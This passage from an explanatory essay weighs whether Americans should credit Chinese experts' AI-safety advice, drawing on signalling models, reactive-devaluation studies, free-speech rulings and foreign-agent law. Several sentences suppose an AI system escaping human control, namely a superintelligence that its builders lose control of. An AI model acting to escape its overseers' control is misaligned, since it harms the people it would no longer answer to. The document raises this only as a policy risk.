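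The North American scientists have some stake in the debate. Krueger told the audience that he had recently founded a nonprofit, Evitable, named in reply to people who call the AI race inevitable. But he gains nothing if China overtakes the United States. The scientists' agreement with each other is weaker evidence than it looks, since they read the same papers and sign the same statements.

Who makes a claim matters much more when listeners can't check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2009) contrasts two ways economists have modelled communication. In one, listeners can verify what they hear, so a speaker can withhold information but can't lie. In the other, listeners can't verify anything, and a speaker loses nothing directly by lying. A rival's expert who makes checkable statements can still mislead people by leaving things out, but listeners can look for what is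 missing.

American laboratories can at least partly check most of the science of AI safety by repeating tests or examining proofs. But Americans can't check whether China's leaders privately fear losing control of AI, or whether Chinese companies would stop if American ones did. Xue probably knows more about those questions than anyone else on the panel, but he is also less free to answer candidly, so his answers are harder to trust.

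### The cheap talk model

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey. In their model, one person knows something and sends a message to a second person, who then takes an action that affects them both. The second person understands what the first one wants and allows for it. They showed that the first person will then, in effect, report only a range in which the truth lies, and that the listener can expect to do better when the two people want more similar things.

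Suppose an expert knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the listener thinks every value equally likely. The listener wants to respond in proportion to the danger, but the expert wants a response 10 points stronger. If the listener believed exact figures, the expert would add 10 to each. The listener would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would add more, and the listener could no longer rely on exact figures.

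A vaguer message can still be believable. This expert has at most two credible messages, "below 30" and "above 30", according to the formula in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT (Wolitzky 2024). If the danger is 20, he would like a response of 30. The milder message produces a response of 15, the middle of its range, while the stronger one produces 65. The truthful message gets him closer to what he wants, so he sends it. An expert who wanted 5 extra points could credibly distinguish three ranges, and one who wanted 25 or more could convey nothing.

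Talk also conveys nothing when the two sides' interests are directly opposed, or when the listener faces a yes-or-no choice and the speaker wants a yes whatever the facts. People who think Beijing would urge Americans to stop under all circumstances are describing the second case. But the United States and China don't have entirely opposed interests in AI, because a system that escaped human control could harm both. Their experts' interests partly overlap, and the dispute is largely about how much they do.

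An adviser who always wants the same thing can sometimes still be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller who has two products and wants to sell either one. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a Chinese scientist who always wanted Americans to worry about AI might still report honestly which of two dangers is worse, or which of two safety tests works better, as long as either answer suited him equally well. American researchers could then learn from his technical judgments while ignoring his general advice to slow down.

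### How far should a warning move the listener?

A simple calculation shows how much the speaker's motive matters. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a danger is real, then hears one of three warnings. The numbers are illustrative.

| Source of the warning | Chance of it if the danger is real | Chance of it if the danger is not real | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
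| A rival who gains if the listener slows down | 90% | 80% | About 33% |
| A disinterested expert | 90% | 20% | About 66% |
| A rival that accepts a costly limit on itself | 60% | 10% | 72% |

In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 300. The rival who gains from a slowdown would warn in 270 of those and in 560 of the other 700. Only 270 of these 830 warnings would be correct, or about 33%, so the listener, who started at 30%, would learn very little. The disinterested expert would also give 270 correct warnings but only 140 false ones, so about 66% of them would be correct.

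A rival that accepts a limit on itself is sending a costly signal, meaning an act that someone insincere would find too damaging to take. Because the limit hurts, the rival accepts it less often even when the danger is real, but it very rarely accepts it when the danger isn't. It accepts the limit in 180 cases where the danger is real and 70 where it isn't, so the listener's belief that the danger is real rises to 72%, higher than after advice from a disinterested expert who gives up nothing by offering it.

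Nobody has measured how often Chinese experts warn of dangers that aren't real. Someone who regards Xue and Zeng as ordinary scientists with government appointments would put the figure nearer 20% than 80%, and should then take their warnings almost as seriously as Krueger's. The argument from interest therefore depends on how readily the two would raise a false alarm, and a motive to raise one is only part of the evidence about that. The arithmetic can't settle which figure is right.

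Silence from a rival's expert can be more informative than a warning. If the rival in the first row gave no warning, the listener's belief should fall from 30% to about 18%, a much bigger change than the warning would have caused. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) builds on earlier work by Randall Calvert to make a related argument about foreign policy. When a biased adviser recommends something unexpected, a leader learns what a neutral adviser couldn't have shown. Americans should therefore pay special attention when a Chinese state adviser says something inconvenient for Beijing.

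Who gives a warning matters more than the order in which people hear it. Suppose a disinterested expert has already raised a listener's belief to 66%. A separate warning from the rival then raises it only to about 68%. People who would keep Chinese experts off official platforms can fairly conclude that Congress would lose little on questions American scientists can answer. People who would invite them can reply that a listener who knows the source is hardly misled. The main danger is that a listener will mistake the rival for a disinterested expert and move from 30% to 66% after a warning that should have raised their belief only to 33%. This is a good reason to tell listeners exactly who the experts are, but a weaker reason to exclude them.

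*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds no simple rule for choosing advisers, even for a leader who cares only about the quality of advice. In its model, one adviser shares the leader's aims, while the other knows more but is biased. As the better-informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first drop the like-minded one, because this keeps the other truthful. The leader drops the better-informed adviser only if the bias grows further. Congress is in a somewhat different position, since it can hear many witnesses and let them question each other, but the model still counts against treating bias alone as a reason to stop listening.

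### Reagan's plan or Gorbachev's

People may also discount a proposal more than the evidence justifies because a rival made it. Lee Ross, a psychologist at Stanford, and his colleague Constance Stillinger called this reactive devaluation.

In their best-known study, Stillinger, Ross and colleagues stopped pedestrians in the United States during the 1980s and described a plan for drastic cuts in American and Soviet nuclear weapons. They told some people that the plan came from President Ronald Reagan, others that it came from unnamed policy analysts, and the rest that it came from the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, but the terms were always the same. When people thought the plan was Reagan's, 90% judged it even-handed or favorable to the United States, compared with 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev.

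Gorbachev had in fact made such a proposal. His program, announced on January 15, 1986, began with a 50% cut in strategic nuclear weapons over five to eight years, according to the National Security Archive. So the pedestrians who heard the true source were the most suspicious. The percentages call for a little caution, because the full paper was still under review at a psychology journal when Ross and Stillinger published an overview in 1991.

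The suspicious pedestrians weren't necessarily irrational. They had to judge whether a complicated bargain favored their country, and knowing that the other side had proposed it gave them a clue. *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (2010), a study of Israeli opinion, argues that when people are unsure what a proposal is worth, an opponent's support for it is reasonable evidence. The survey shows that the name had a large effect, but not whether an effect that large was justified.

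Later work found the same tendency elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford asked students to rate possible plans for selling the university's investments connected to apartheid South Africa. The students rated a plan higher when it was hypothetical than after the university had announced it, even though Stanford was not their enemy. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports three studies of a more serious conflict. In the first, Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan by their own government lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians. In the second, both Jewish and Arab citizens of Israel rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

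Maoz and colleagues also found that people distrust domestic opponents. Jewish hawks thought a proposal was relatively bad for their own people when they heard that a dovish Israeli government had made it, while Jewish doves did not. Some of the hostility to the Capitol panel may likewise have been hostility to Sanders. In the third study, the researchers looked at how people interpret a proposal's terms, since the same words can seem to promise different things depending on who offers them.

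An opponent's reaction can change opinions too. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read a news report about a concession Israel had offered. They viewed the concession more favorably when the report said the Palestinians had rejected it than when it said they had accepted it. Leaders of friendly countries can also influence opinion. *The Competing Influence of Policy Content and Political Cues* describes an experiment on the agreement between President Trump and Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, to turn back asylum seekers at the US-Canada border during the COVID-19 pandemic. Both Canadians and Americans changed their views of the policy when they heard that the neighboring country's leader had endorsed it.

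These experiments tested bargains and policies, so they apply better to Xue's proposals than to Zeng's scientific warnings. Xue proposed joint safety protocols, and two weeks later so did Scott Bessent, though he meant an intergovernmental agreement with a narrower purpose. Readers can test their own reactions by imagining that Xue and Bessent had made each other's proposals.

### What Xue and Zeng told the panel

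Much of what the two men said is easy to check. Xue listed China's laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity, its temporary measures for generative AI, and a set of voluntary commitments that Chinese companies signed in Shanghai. Zeng said that ten ministries had recently issued rules on AI that imitates people, which include limits on emotionally close interactions with children. He also said his institute had identified 94 classes of AI safety threat, each with a counterpart in human behavior. The laws and commitments are public documents, and other researchers can examine the list of threats.

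The main risk with statements like these is omission. Xue called the Chinese system "multi-layer" and "balanced" but didn't add that its binding rules deal mostly with political content, privacy and bias. An American specialist on Chinese law sitting beside him could easily have pointed that out.

Xue's claim that the United States and China are not in an AI race was his most useful one for Beijing, because Americans who believed it would have less reason to hurry or to restrict chip sales. He argued that a newcomer from anywhere could upset today's leaders, so the real contest is a worldwide one to build the best model that is also safe. This is a reasonable point about companies, but it is misleading about the two governments, because both have published plans to lead. Xue himself mentioned "the geopolitical rivalry" moments later, and after the panel he was still discussing who would come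 out ahead. Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance* summarizes his view that the winners of the AI era will be those who combine technology with infrastructure, institutions and social trust.

Americans don't have to trust Xue on this question, since they can read China's plans. Tegmark offered a better argument against racing, one that doesn't require denying the rivalry. He said that whoever reaches superintelligence first will be the first to lose control of it. If he is right, each government has a selfish reason to hold back, just as the United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war without trusting each other. His argument depends on whether he is right about the danger, which has nothing to do with China.

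Xue's call to help poorer countries gain access to AI also suits Beijing, but that doesn't make it a bad idea. The United States sells AI abroad too, and Xue wanted the two countries to do the work together.

Both men have also backed a halt to superintelligence, and Zeng opposes letting AI make nuclear decisions. These limits would restrict Chinese laboratories and generals as much as American ones. According to the argument from interest, Beijing wants the United States to slow down alone, but neither guest asked for that.

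This counts only modestly in their favor. A professor who signs a statement doesn't commit his government, and Beijing has not adopted the halt that Zeng supports. Zeng may face consequences at home if officials dislike his endorsement, but it requires no sacrifice from the Chinese state. China would show that it was willing to give something up only if it accepted the halt and let others verify its compliance.

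Zeng also said that the world needs scientists who speak "from the perspective of science, not from the perspective of benefit", and presented all four panelists as examples. No one in the audience could verify that he was one. A listener who doubts it can still use his arguments about superintelligence, but should be slower to accept Xue's assurance that China "recognizes the AI risks" and is trying to balance safety with innovation. The actions of Chinese regulators and companies would be better evidence for that assurance.

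### Lyman's account of the two men

Sam Lyman described the panel as two Chinese officials advising the United States "on slowing its own AI buildout". The transcript supports this only loosely, because Zeng wanted superintelligence stopped everywhere.

Lyman charges that Xue repeated an attack on chip export controls from Chinese state television, but the transcript does not support this, and he gets the timing wrong by a year. He gives the correct dates for the television interview, CGTN's *DeepSeek shows how innovation can outpace raw computing power, says expert* (2025), and for the panel, but says they were "less than three months" apart in one passage and two months apart in another, probably because he misread the year. The mistake matters because he uses the short gap to suggest that Xue carried a current message from Chinese television to the Senate.

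Lyman also writes that Xue called the controls "counterproductive", but the word may not be Xue's. On the CGTN page, it appears in the broadcaster's summary, which says that the restrictions drove Chinese companies to innovate. Lyman at first acknowledges that he is quoting CGTN's framing, but later treats the word as Xue's. Xue may well agree with that description. If he does, Americans should discount his opinion somewhat, because a country that suffers from a restriction has an obvious reason to say it doesn't work. They can also compare his opinion with the performance of Chinese chips and models.

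The other articles and interviews Lyman lists show that both men have often appeared in Chinese state media. He concludes that they spent years following a state-media "playbook" on the same debates the data center moratorium addresses. But the titles and summaries he gives concern AI ethics, DeepSeek, and whether Western countries have too much influence over global rules. None is about electricity bills or permits for data centers.

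Lyman also leaves out Xue's fellowship at Brookings and adjunct professorship at Carnegie Mellon University. But he was right to bring up the State Council post. The audience should have heard about it, because it bears directly on how freely Xue could answer when Sanders asked him what China was doing about the risks of AI.

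## Do foreigners have a right to be heard in American debates?

Someone who trusted Xue Lan and Zeng Yi completely could still object to their speaking at the Capitol. They could argue that Americans should decide American AI policy, and that an outsider's advice is interference even when it is good. Defenders of the panel can reply that American AI could harm people in China, which gives those people a claim to be heard, or that Americans have a right to listen to whomever they like.

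### Self-government

According to the argument from self-government, the people who live under a country's laws should make them. If Congress halted data center construction, Americans would lose the jobs or escape the higher electricity bills, and they could vote out the members responsible if it went badly. None of this would affect Xue in Beijing. The Supreme Court relied on the same idea when it let states refuse to hire foreign citizens as police officers, writing that "the right to govern is reserved to citizens." Kavanaugh (2011) later used that line in *Bluman v. Federal Election Commission*, a ruling on election spending.

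This argument is strong when it is about voting and holding office, but weaker when it is about speech. Neither Xue nor Zeng could vote on Sanders's bill, and anyone they persuaded would still be an American making up her own mind. Supporters of exclusion can answer that people without votes get their way by persuading people who have them, which is why companies pay lobbyists. That answer is weak against Xue and Zeng, two professors who gave their names and made arguments. It is strongest when a foreigner offers money or hides who he is, because the citizen's decision is then less her own.

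The argument also covers more people than its supporters may want. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007) noted in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that some laws bind foreigners abroad, who had no part in making them. American chip controls, for example, also restrict foreign buyers who want to resell the chips. If living under a law entitles people to a say in it, a data center owner in Malaysia has some claim to be heard on export controls.

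### Reciprocity

Representative Harrigan objected to the panel on grounds of reciprocity. Chinese experts can address American lawmakers in public, while Americans can address Chinese officials only on the party's terms. Refusing Chinese experts a platform until Beijing offers Americans one would remove the imbalance and might give Beijing a reason to bargain.

The threat is probably too weak to change anything in China. A government that punishes its own professors for criticizing it values control at home more than a video appearance on Capitol Hill. Much of the harm would fall on the Americans who wanted to listen.

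In 1962 Congress wrote a kind of reciprocity into law. It ordered the Post Office to hold back communist propaganda from abroad, but exempted mail sent under reciprocal cultural agreements. When the law reached the Supreme Court, the government argued that Congress hadn't wanted to subsidize propaganda from countries that kept American publications out. Justice William Brennan rejected that argument in a concurring opinion, writing that the lack of free speech elsewhere "can never justify emulating the practice of restrictive regimes".

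Brennan was explaining what the Constitution forbids the government to do. A senator choosing his own guests may still consider reciprocity, and could reasonably ask a Chinese university to host an American critic in return.

### The all-affected principle

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray (2024) illustrate it in *The All-Affected Principle* with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas cools the planet by firing sulfur into the atmosphere. Some countries get a better climate and others get worse storms, but people outside the United States have no democratic way to stop him. Someone in Shanghai would have much the same complaint if the billionaire were instead building a superintelligence he couldn't control.

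The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but its implications troubled him. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should be allowed to take part in US elections because the results mattered so much to them.

Goodin accepted that sort of conclusion. He argued that the principle must include everyone a decision might affect, because nobody can tell exactly whom it will affect until it is made. For many decisions that means nearly everyone in the world, and he thought they should all have a vote, exercised through representatives.

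The critique *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one. But it argues that people wanted a principle for deciding where one electorate ends and another begins, and one that includes nearly everyone can't do that. It also questions whether people with very different stakes should have an equal say.

Another critique, *Defining the demos*, would let a community run its own affairs as long as it didn't harm outsiders. On this view, people in China have a right to be protected from an uncontrollable American AI system, but no right to help write the American law that protects them. Americans would still have some reason to listen to outsiders, who often know best what is hurting them. That reason is weaker for superintelligence than for a polluted river, because American researchers understand superintelligence as well as anyone.

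A modest version of the principle avoids most of these problems. Mark Warren, who defends it in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, treats it as a standard for judging who should be included and doesn't prescribe how institutions should be designed. Fung and Gray point out that people can have influence without a vote, for example by speaking at a council meeting or writing an opinion article. Lawmakers could also have a duty to consider how their decisions affect outsiders. Sanders's panel fits this version because it let two foreigners speak but gave them no vote.

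Even so, the principle only partly supports hearing Xue and Zeng. More than a billion people in China have a claim to be heard, and Beijing-appointed advisers don't obviously speak for them. The claim's strength also depends on the subject. People in China have a large stake in whether American developers can control superintelligence, but almost none in Maryland's electricity prices.

If exposure to a danger entitles people to a hearing, the Chinese government owes Americans one too, since a Chinese AI system that escaped control could harm them. This gives Harrigan's complaint a better basis.

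### The listener's interest

A defender of the panel can argue that self-government is a reason to let foreigners speak, whether or not foreigners deserve to be heard. Citizens decide how to vote partly by hearing arguments, so a government that keeps an argument from them interferes with their decision, wherever the argument came from. Justice Brennan warned in 1965 of "a barren marketplace of ideas that had only sellers and no buyers".

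The main objection to letting foreigners be heard is that listeners can be wrong, and their votes then affect people who never listened. But preventing that would let officials decide which arguments citizens can be trusted to hear, and they would be tempted to use that power on American speakers too.

Listeners' interest also has limits. People who want to hear Xue can't demand that a senator lend Xue a room. They gain nothing from being fooled about who is speaking, so their interest offers little protection to a Chinese account that poses as a worried mother.

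American judges have found this argument useful because it lets them protect foreign ideas without deciding whether foreigners have rights.

### Lamont's magazine

In 1963 the Post Office held back a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese government magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, who published and distributed pamphlets. Under a 1962 law, customs officials examined unsealed mail from certain countries at 10 or 11 screening points. If they judged an item to be "communist political propaganda", the Post Office sent the addressee a card. Unless he returned the card within 20 days, officials destroyed the item. Until March 1965, they also kept a list of people who had said they wanted such material.

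Lamont sued instead of returning the card. The Post Office took the lawsuit to mean that he wanted the propaganda, and stopped detaining his mail. He continued the case because he now objected to being on the list.

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), all eight justices who took part ruled that the law was unconstitutional. Douglas relied on the narrow ground that the government may not make people ask in writing for mail they have a right to receive. He expected this requirement to frighten people off, especially teachers without tenure and anyone whose job depended on a security clearance, because they would have to tell the government that they wanted to read something it had officially condemned.

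According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, *Lamont v. Postmaster General* was the first case in which the Court struck down a federal law under the Constitution's guarantees of free speech and a free press, and the first in which it recognized a right to receive ideas. The justices did not say that Beijing had any right to send the magazine. Brennan wrote that the case might have been "troublesome" if Lamont had relied on the sender's rights, but Lamont had relied on his own.

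The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Listeners' Rights in the Time of Propaganda* argues that the ruling matters as much now as it did during the Cold War, because governments again want to restrict foreign media they consider malign. Anyone who wants to "filter" Chinese influence by controlling what Americans read would have to get around this ruling.

### Mandel's telephone call

The government did much better when it kept out the speaker. In 1969 students at Stanford invited Ernest Mandel, a Belgian journalist and Marxist theorist, to a conference on technology and the Third World. Immigration law barred people who advocated "world communism", but the attorney general could make exceptions. Mandel had visited under such exceptions in 1962 and 1968, and the State Department recommended another.

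The immigration service refused on the attorney general's behalf. It said Mandel had gone far beyond the stated purposes of his 1968 trip, although the State Department admitted he might not have known about any conditions. He then gave one of his planned talks to a meeting in New York by transatlantic telephone.

American professors sued for the chance to question him in person. They won in the lower court, where two of the three judges held that citizens' right to hear a foreigner defend his views was part of the essence of self-government. The Supreme Court reversed the decision, six to three.

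In *Kleindienst v. Mandel*, Justice Harry Blackmun (1972) agreed that the professors had a constitutional interest in hearing Mandel. He said books, tapes and telephone calls didn't remove that interest, because they might lack the particular qualities of "sustained, face-to-face debate, discussion and questioning". But Mandel himself had no right to enter, and the Court had long given Congress almost complete power over admission. So if officials give a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason, meaning one that looks lawful and is given in good faith, judges will not question it or weigh it against the listeners' interest.

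Blackmun feared that closer review would force judges to admit every excluded foreigner, since almost all of them have somebody who would like to meet them, or to start comparing audiences and ideas. The worry is fair, but judging by the government's own figures, closer review would probably have been manageable. Between 1967 and 1971, the attorney general received 25,440 requests for exceptions that other officials had already endorsed, and refused 43 of them.

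Douglas, who had written the *Lamont* opinion, asked in dissent whether the attorney general could also exclude someone for saying the earth is round. Thurgood Marshall argued in another dissent that the government should need a compelling reason, not just a legitimate one, to stop Americans from hearing a speaker.

### Foreign money in elections

Benjamin Bluman, a Canadian lawyer working in New York on a temporary visa, wanted to give money to three candidates, including President Obama. He also wanted to print flyers supporting Obama and hand them out in Central Park. Asenath Steiman, a medical resident with Canadian and Israeli citizenship, wanted to support Republicans. Federal law prohibited all of this. Congress had tightened the law in 2002, partly because a Senate committee found that the Chinese government had tried in the 1990s to influence American policy and elections by financing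 campaigns.

A federal court in Washington upheld the ban, and the Supreme Court affirmed in 2012 without an opinion. Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, based his ruling on the argument from self-government. The Supreme Court had already let states exclude foreign citizens from juries, police forces and public school teaching. He thought spending money to influence an election was at least as close to self-government as teaching in a school, so the country had a compelling interest in barring foreigners from such spending.

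Bluman and Steiman pointed out that children and American companies can't vote either, yet they may spend money on elections. Kavanaugh answered that those groups belong to the American political community and temporary visitors do not. Congress had exempted permanent residents, and he thought this reasonable because they have a long-term stake in the country and can serve in its armed forces.

Kavanaugh also limited the decision. The ban covers donations to candidates and parties, and spending to expressly urge people to vote for or against a candidate. It does not cover issue advocacy, such as an advertisement that criticizes data centers without mentioning an election. Bluman and Steiman feared that losing would encourage Congress to ban foreigners from lobbying or speaking about public policy. He replied that the ruling "should not be read to support such bans".

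Critics attack the decision from both sides. *Contextualizing Corruption*, a law review article, says it has "shaky foundations" because it depends on old cases about foreigners in public jobs and conflicts with the Supreme Court's later hostility to rules that favor some speakers over others. The Campaign Legal Center's *Kavanaugh Decision Created Opening for Foreign Interference in U.S. Elections* argues that the ban is now too narrow, because foreign governments can secretly spend millions on political advertising if they avoid openly asking for votes.

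The Center has identified a gap that would be difficult to close. A broader ban could stop a foreign government from disguising election advertising as a discussion of issues, but it could also stop a Canadian scientist in Boston from paying to print a pamphlet about AI safety.

### Foreign organisations abroad

Bluman lived in New York, but the Supreme Court considered the rights of foreigners outside the country in a dispute about AIDS programs. A 2003 law offered money to organisations fighting the disease abroad if they adopted a policy explicitly opposing prostitution and sex trafficking. Several American groups wanted to stay neutral on prostitution because they worked with prostitutes. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government couldn't impose the condition on them. The groups then asked for the same protection for their foreign affiliates, which often shared their names and logos.

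In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled five to three against foreign affiliates of American organisations. The majority held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that each affiliate was legally separate from its American partner. It reasoned that if foreigners abroad had such rights, they could use the US Constitution to challenge the actions of American soldiers and intelligence officers overseas.

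Justice Stephen Breyer argued in dissent that his colleagues had asked the wrong question. He said the case was about American speakers, because audiences identify a speaker by its name and logo and never see its incorporation papers. The majority didn't deny that Americans have their own rights, but found that this condition applied to someone else.

### The TikTok ruling

The most recent of these rulings involved China directly. In 2024 Congress passed a law to stop American companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok unless its US operation was free of Chinese control. The app had more than 170 million American users. The government said the law was needed because China could collect those users' data and secretly change which videos they saw.

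An appeals court accepted both reasons. The Supreme Court also unanimously upheld the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *TikTok, Inc. v. Garland*, but its opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) relies only on the concern about data collection. The justices concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone, so they didn't have to decide whether fear of Chinese manipulation could justify it. They stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their decision and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need separate consideration.

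Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, was glad that his colleagues hadn't endorsed the argument about manipulation. He noted that newspapers also choose what to show people without explaining how. He added that Americans keep their right to speak even when they decide what to say "in concert with a foreign adversary". Gorsuch wrote only for himself and called his observations tentative, but they directly contradict the idea that Sanders or CodePink would lose constitutional protection by cooperating with people in Beijing.

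### The panel, a visa, a grant and an article

These decisions let the government restrict foreign visitors and foreign election money much more easily than Americans' access to foreign ideas. The results are slightly odd. Officials could keep Mandel out of New York while his audience there listened to him by telephone. The professors who wanted to question him lost something at least as valuable as Lamont's magazine, but judges defer to the government on who may enter the country.

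Xue and Zeng were in a similar position in April. They spoke from abroad, so the Constitution gave them no right to address anyone in Washington, but Sanders and his American audience did have constitutional rights. A law against holding video calls with Chinese scientists would probably fail for much the same reason as the law on communist mail, and Congress couldn't defend it as an immigration rule, because the callers don't enter the country. Keeping the two men off an official platform would be far easier, because nobody has a right to address senators. Sanders could have declined to invite them.

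If Zeng had applied for a visa to attend in person, the government could have stopped him more easily. Officials would have needed a ground in immigration law and a reason that looked sincere, and after *Mandel* his hosts would have had little chance of overturning a refusal. But Zeng could still have joined by video, so a refusal would have kept out very few of his ideas. It would mainly have prevented the longer conversations that scientists have in person, a loss Marshall mentioned in his *Mandel* dissent. In 1952 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* devoted an issue to American visa policy, with statements from Albert Einstein and Hans Bethe, and its editors concluded that the policy was holding back American science.

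A foreign grant to an American nonprofit is lawful under the rule in *Bluman* unless it pays for election spending. The moratorium letter to Congress didn't ask anyone to vote for or against a candidate, so the rule wouldn't have barred a foreign donor from financing it. Congress could try to extend the ban on foreign election spending to issue advocacy. A donor living abroad would have a weak case against such a law, but an American nonprofit could argue that Congress was cutting off money for the nonprofit's own speech. Lyman's proposal to disclose foreign funding would interfere less, because the nonprofit could still take the money and say what it liked.

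A China Daily article about American power bills has the strongest protection of the four because it is similar to Lamont's *Peking Review*. The government can't make Americans ask permission to read it, although in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) the Supreme Court allowed some official labeling of foreign propaganda. Fake accounts have much less protection. X is a private company, so the First Amendment doesn't prevent it from deleting them, and operators in China have no American free speech rights. An American who agreed with one of their cartoons about electricity prices could still post it under his own name.

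## How has the US government responded to suspected foreign influence?

The First Amendment leaves Congress little room to keep foreign arguments from Americans, but Congress can require some speakers to disclose whom they work for. During 2026, Republican lawmakers and the Justice Department repeatedly invoked that power, mainly through the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). Several of the lawmakers had opponents of data centers in mind.

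### Who has to register under FARA?

Congress passed the Foreign Agents Registration Act in 1938 to expose Nazi and Communist propaganda, and in 1966 it shifted the law's focus toward lobbying. A person must register only if she both has a certain relationship with a foreign principal and does certain kinds of work for it in the United States.

The law firm Wiley explains in *DOJ Reminds Public of Penalties for Unregistered Foreign Agents* that foreign principals include companies and private individuals as well as governments and political parties. They can also include American citizens whose permanent home is abroad. Neville Roy Singham, who lives in Shanghai, could therefore count as one.

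An agent is anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign principal, or of an intermediary that a foreign principal mostly controls or finances. "Request" is the loosest of these terms, and a federal appeals court placed it somewhere between a command and a plea in a 1982 case about an American group that raised money for Irish republicans. On that reading, a Chinese newspaper doesn't turn its readers into agents by urging Americans to oppose data centers, but a Chinese official might turn an organiser into one by privately asking her to hold a rally.

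Prosecutors need evidence that the foreign principal asked for the work. Agreeing with a foreign government or accepting a foreign grant isn't enough. Lyman's reports on data center opponents contain very little evidence of such a request.

The activity requirement is much easier to meet. It covers raising or handing out money for the principal and trying to influence "any section of the public" on American policy, so a leaflet or a podcast could qualify. ICNL (2025), a nonprofit that works on civil society law, complained that FARA treats a paid lobbyist for the Chinese government much like a volunteer who passes on Canadians' donations after a Florida hurricane.

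The law exempts diplomats, lawyers representing clients, ordinary trade, and work that doesn't mainly serve a foreign interest. It also exempts academic and scientific work, but under the department's regulations scholars lose that exemption if they engage in political activity for their principal. An American who compares safety tests with a laboratory in Beijing doesn't have to register, but she probably would if she made an agreement with the laboratory to lobby Congress for joint standards.

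The department sometimes tells people in advance whether they must register. Mayer Brown's *FARA Enforcement in 2025* (2026) summarises a batch of these opinions, and three of them bear on AI advocacy:

- In October 2024 an American planned to lobby for a foreign environmental group that wanted sanctions on foreign fossil fuels. The department said he had to register, and rejected the argument that the whole world's population would benefit.
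- The same month it told an American nonprofit to register if it co-hosted a conference abroad with a foreign organisation and paid for American policymakers to attend.
- In June 2025 it said that an American organisation could build on a foreign group's work without registering, provided that it focused on harms at home and no foreign government or party directed it.

A campaigner employed by a foreign AI safety charity would presumably get the first answer, even if she believed she was protecting everyone. An American group with foreign donors and its own agenda looks more like the third case.

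Registration is laborious. An agent must register within ten days, report on her activities every six months, label the material she distributes and send the Justice Department a copy within 48 hours, according to King & Spalding's *Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement in the Twenty First Century*. Someone who willfully fails to register faces up to five years in prison, and the department's *FARA Index and Act* also lists deportation for noncitizens. But FARA doesn't forbid any of the activities it covers, and a registered agent may still say whatever she likes.

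A second law, Section 951, applies only to agents of foreign governments and officials, who commit a crime if they act in the United States without first notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors mostly use it against people who secretly gather information or buy technology.

### Barry Keene's Canadian films

The Supreme Court considered FARA's labels in *Meese v. Keene* (1987). The Justice Department had classified three films from the National Film Board of Canada, one about nuclear war and two about acid rain, as "political propaganda" under the law, so they had to carry a notice that a registered foreign agent was distributing them. Barry Keene, a California state senator, wanted to show the films but feared that voters would see him as a propagandist. He produced survey evidence that they would.

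The Court ruled against Keene, five to three. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Keene could still show the films and add any explanation he liked, so the law gave audiences more information without withholding any. He treated "political propaganda" as a neutral legal term that covered both true and false statements. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that the public would take the term as a reason to distrust the films. Congress seems to have agreed, because in 1995 it changed the term to "informational materials".

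The decision gives the government good authority to require a label on a pamphlet that a Chinese agency pays an American firm to distribute, for example, but no general power to label people whose opinions happen to suit a foreign state. The Canadian films also show how readily the law can apply to a sincere warning about a shared danger, even one from a friendly country.

### The change of policy in 2025

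Prosecutors brought only seven criminal cases under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) between 1966 and 2016, according to a speech by Hickey, then a senior official in the Justice Department's national security division. Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election revived enforcement of the law, and people in both parties have since come under suspicion. Fox News lists Rudy Giuliani and Tom Barrack on the right, and Senator Bob Menendez and Representative Henry Cuellar on the left.

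Attorney General Pam Bondi reversed course on her first day in office in February 2025, telling prosecutors to limit criminal charges under both laws to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors" and to rely otherwise on civil enforcement and guidance. She also closed the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, saying she wanted to free resources and prevent the "weaponization" of prosecutors' discretion. When members of Congress asked the government in 2026 to find covert foreign influence on the data center debate, the FBI no longer had the unit that specialised in such cases.

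In September 2025, however, the White House directed the FBI-led terrorism task forces, in a memorandum on political violence, to pursue violations of the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) by nonprofits, Americans living abroad, and Americans with close foreign ties. The law firm Mayer Brown warned think tanks and universities with foreign funding that officials might use FARA to investigate them, calling it "an appealing tool" against people with foreign ties whom someone in power dislikes.

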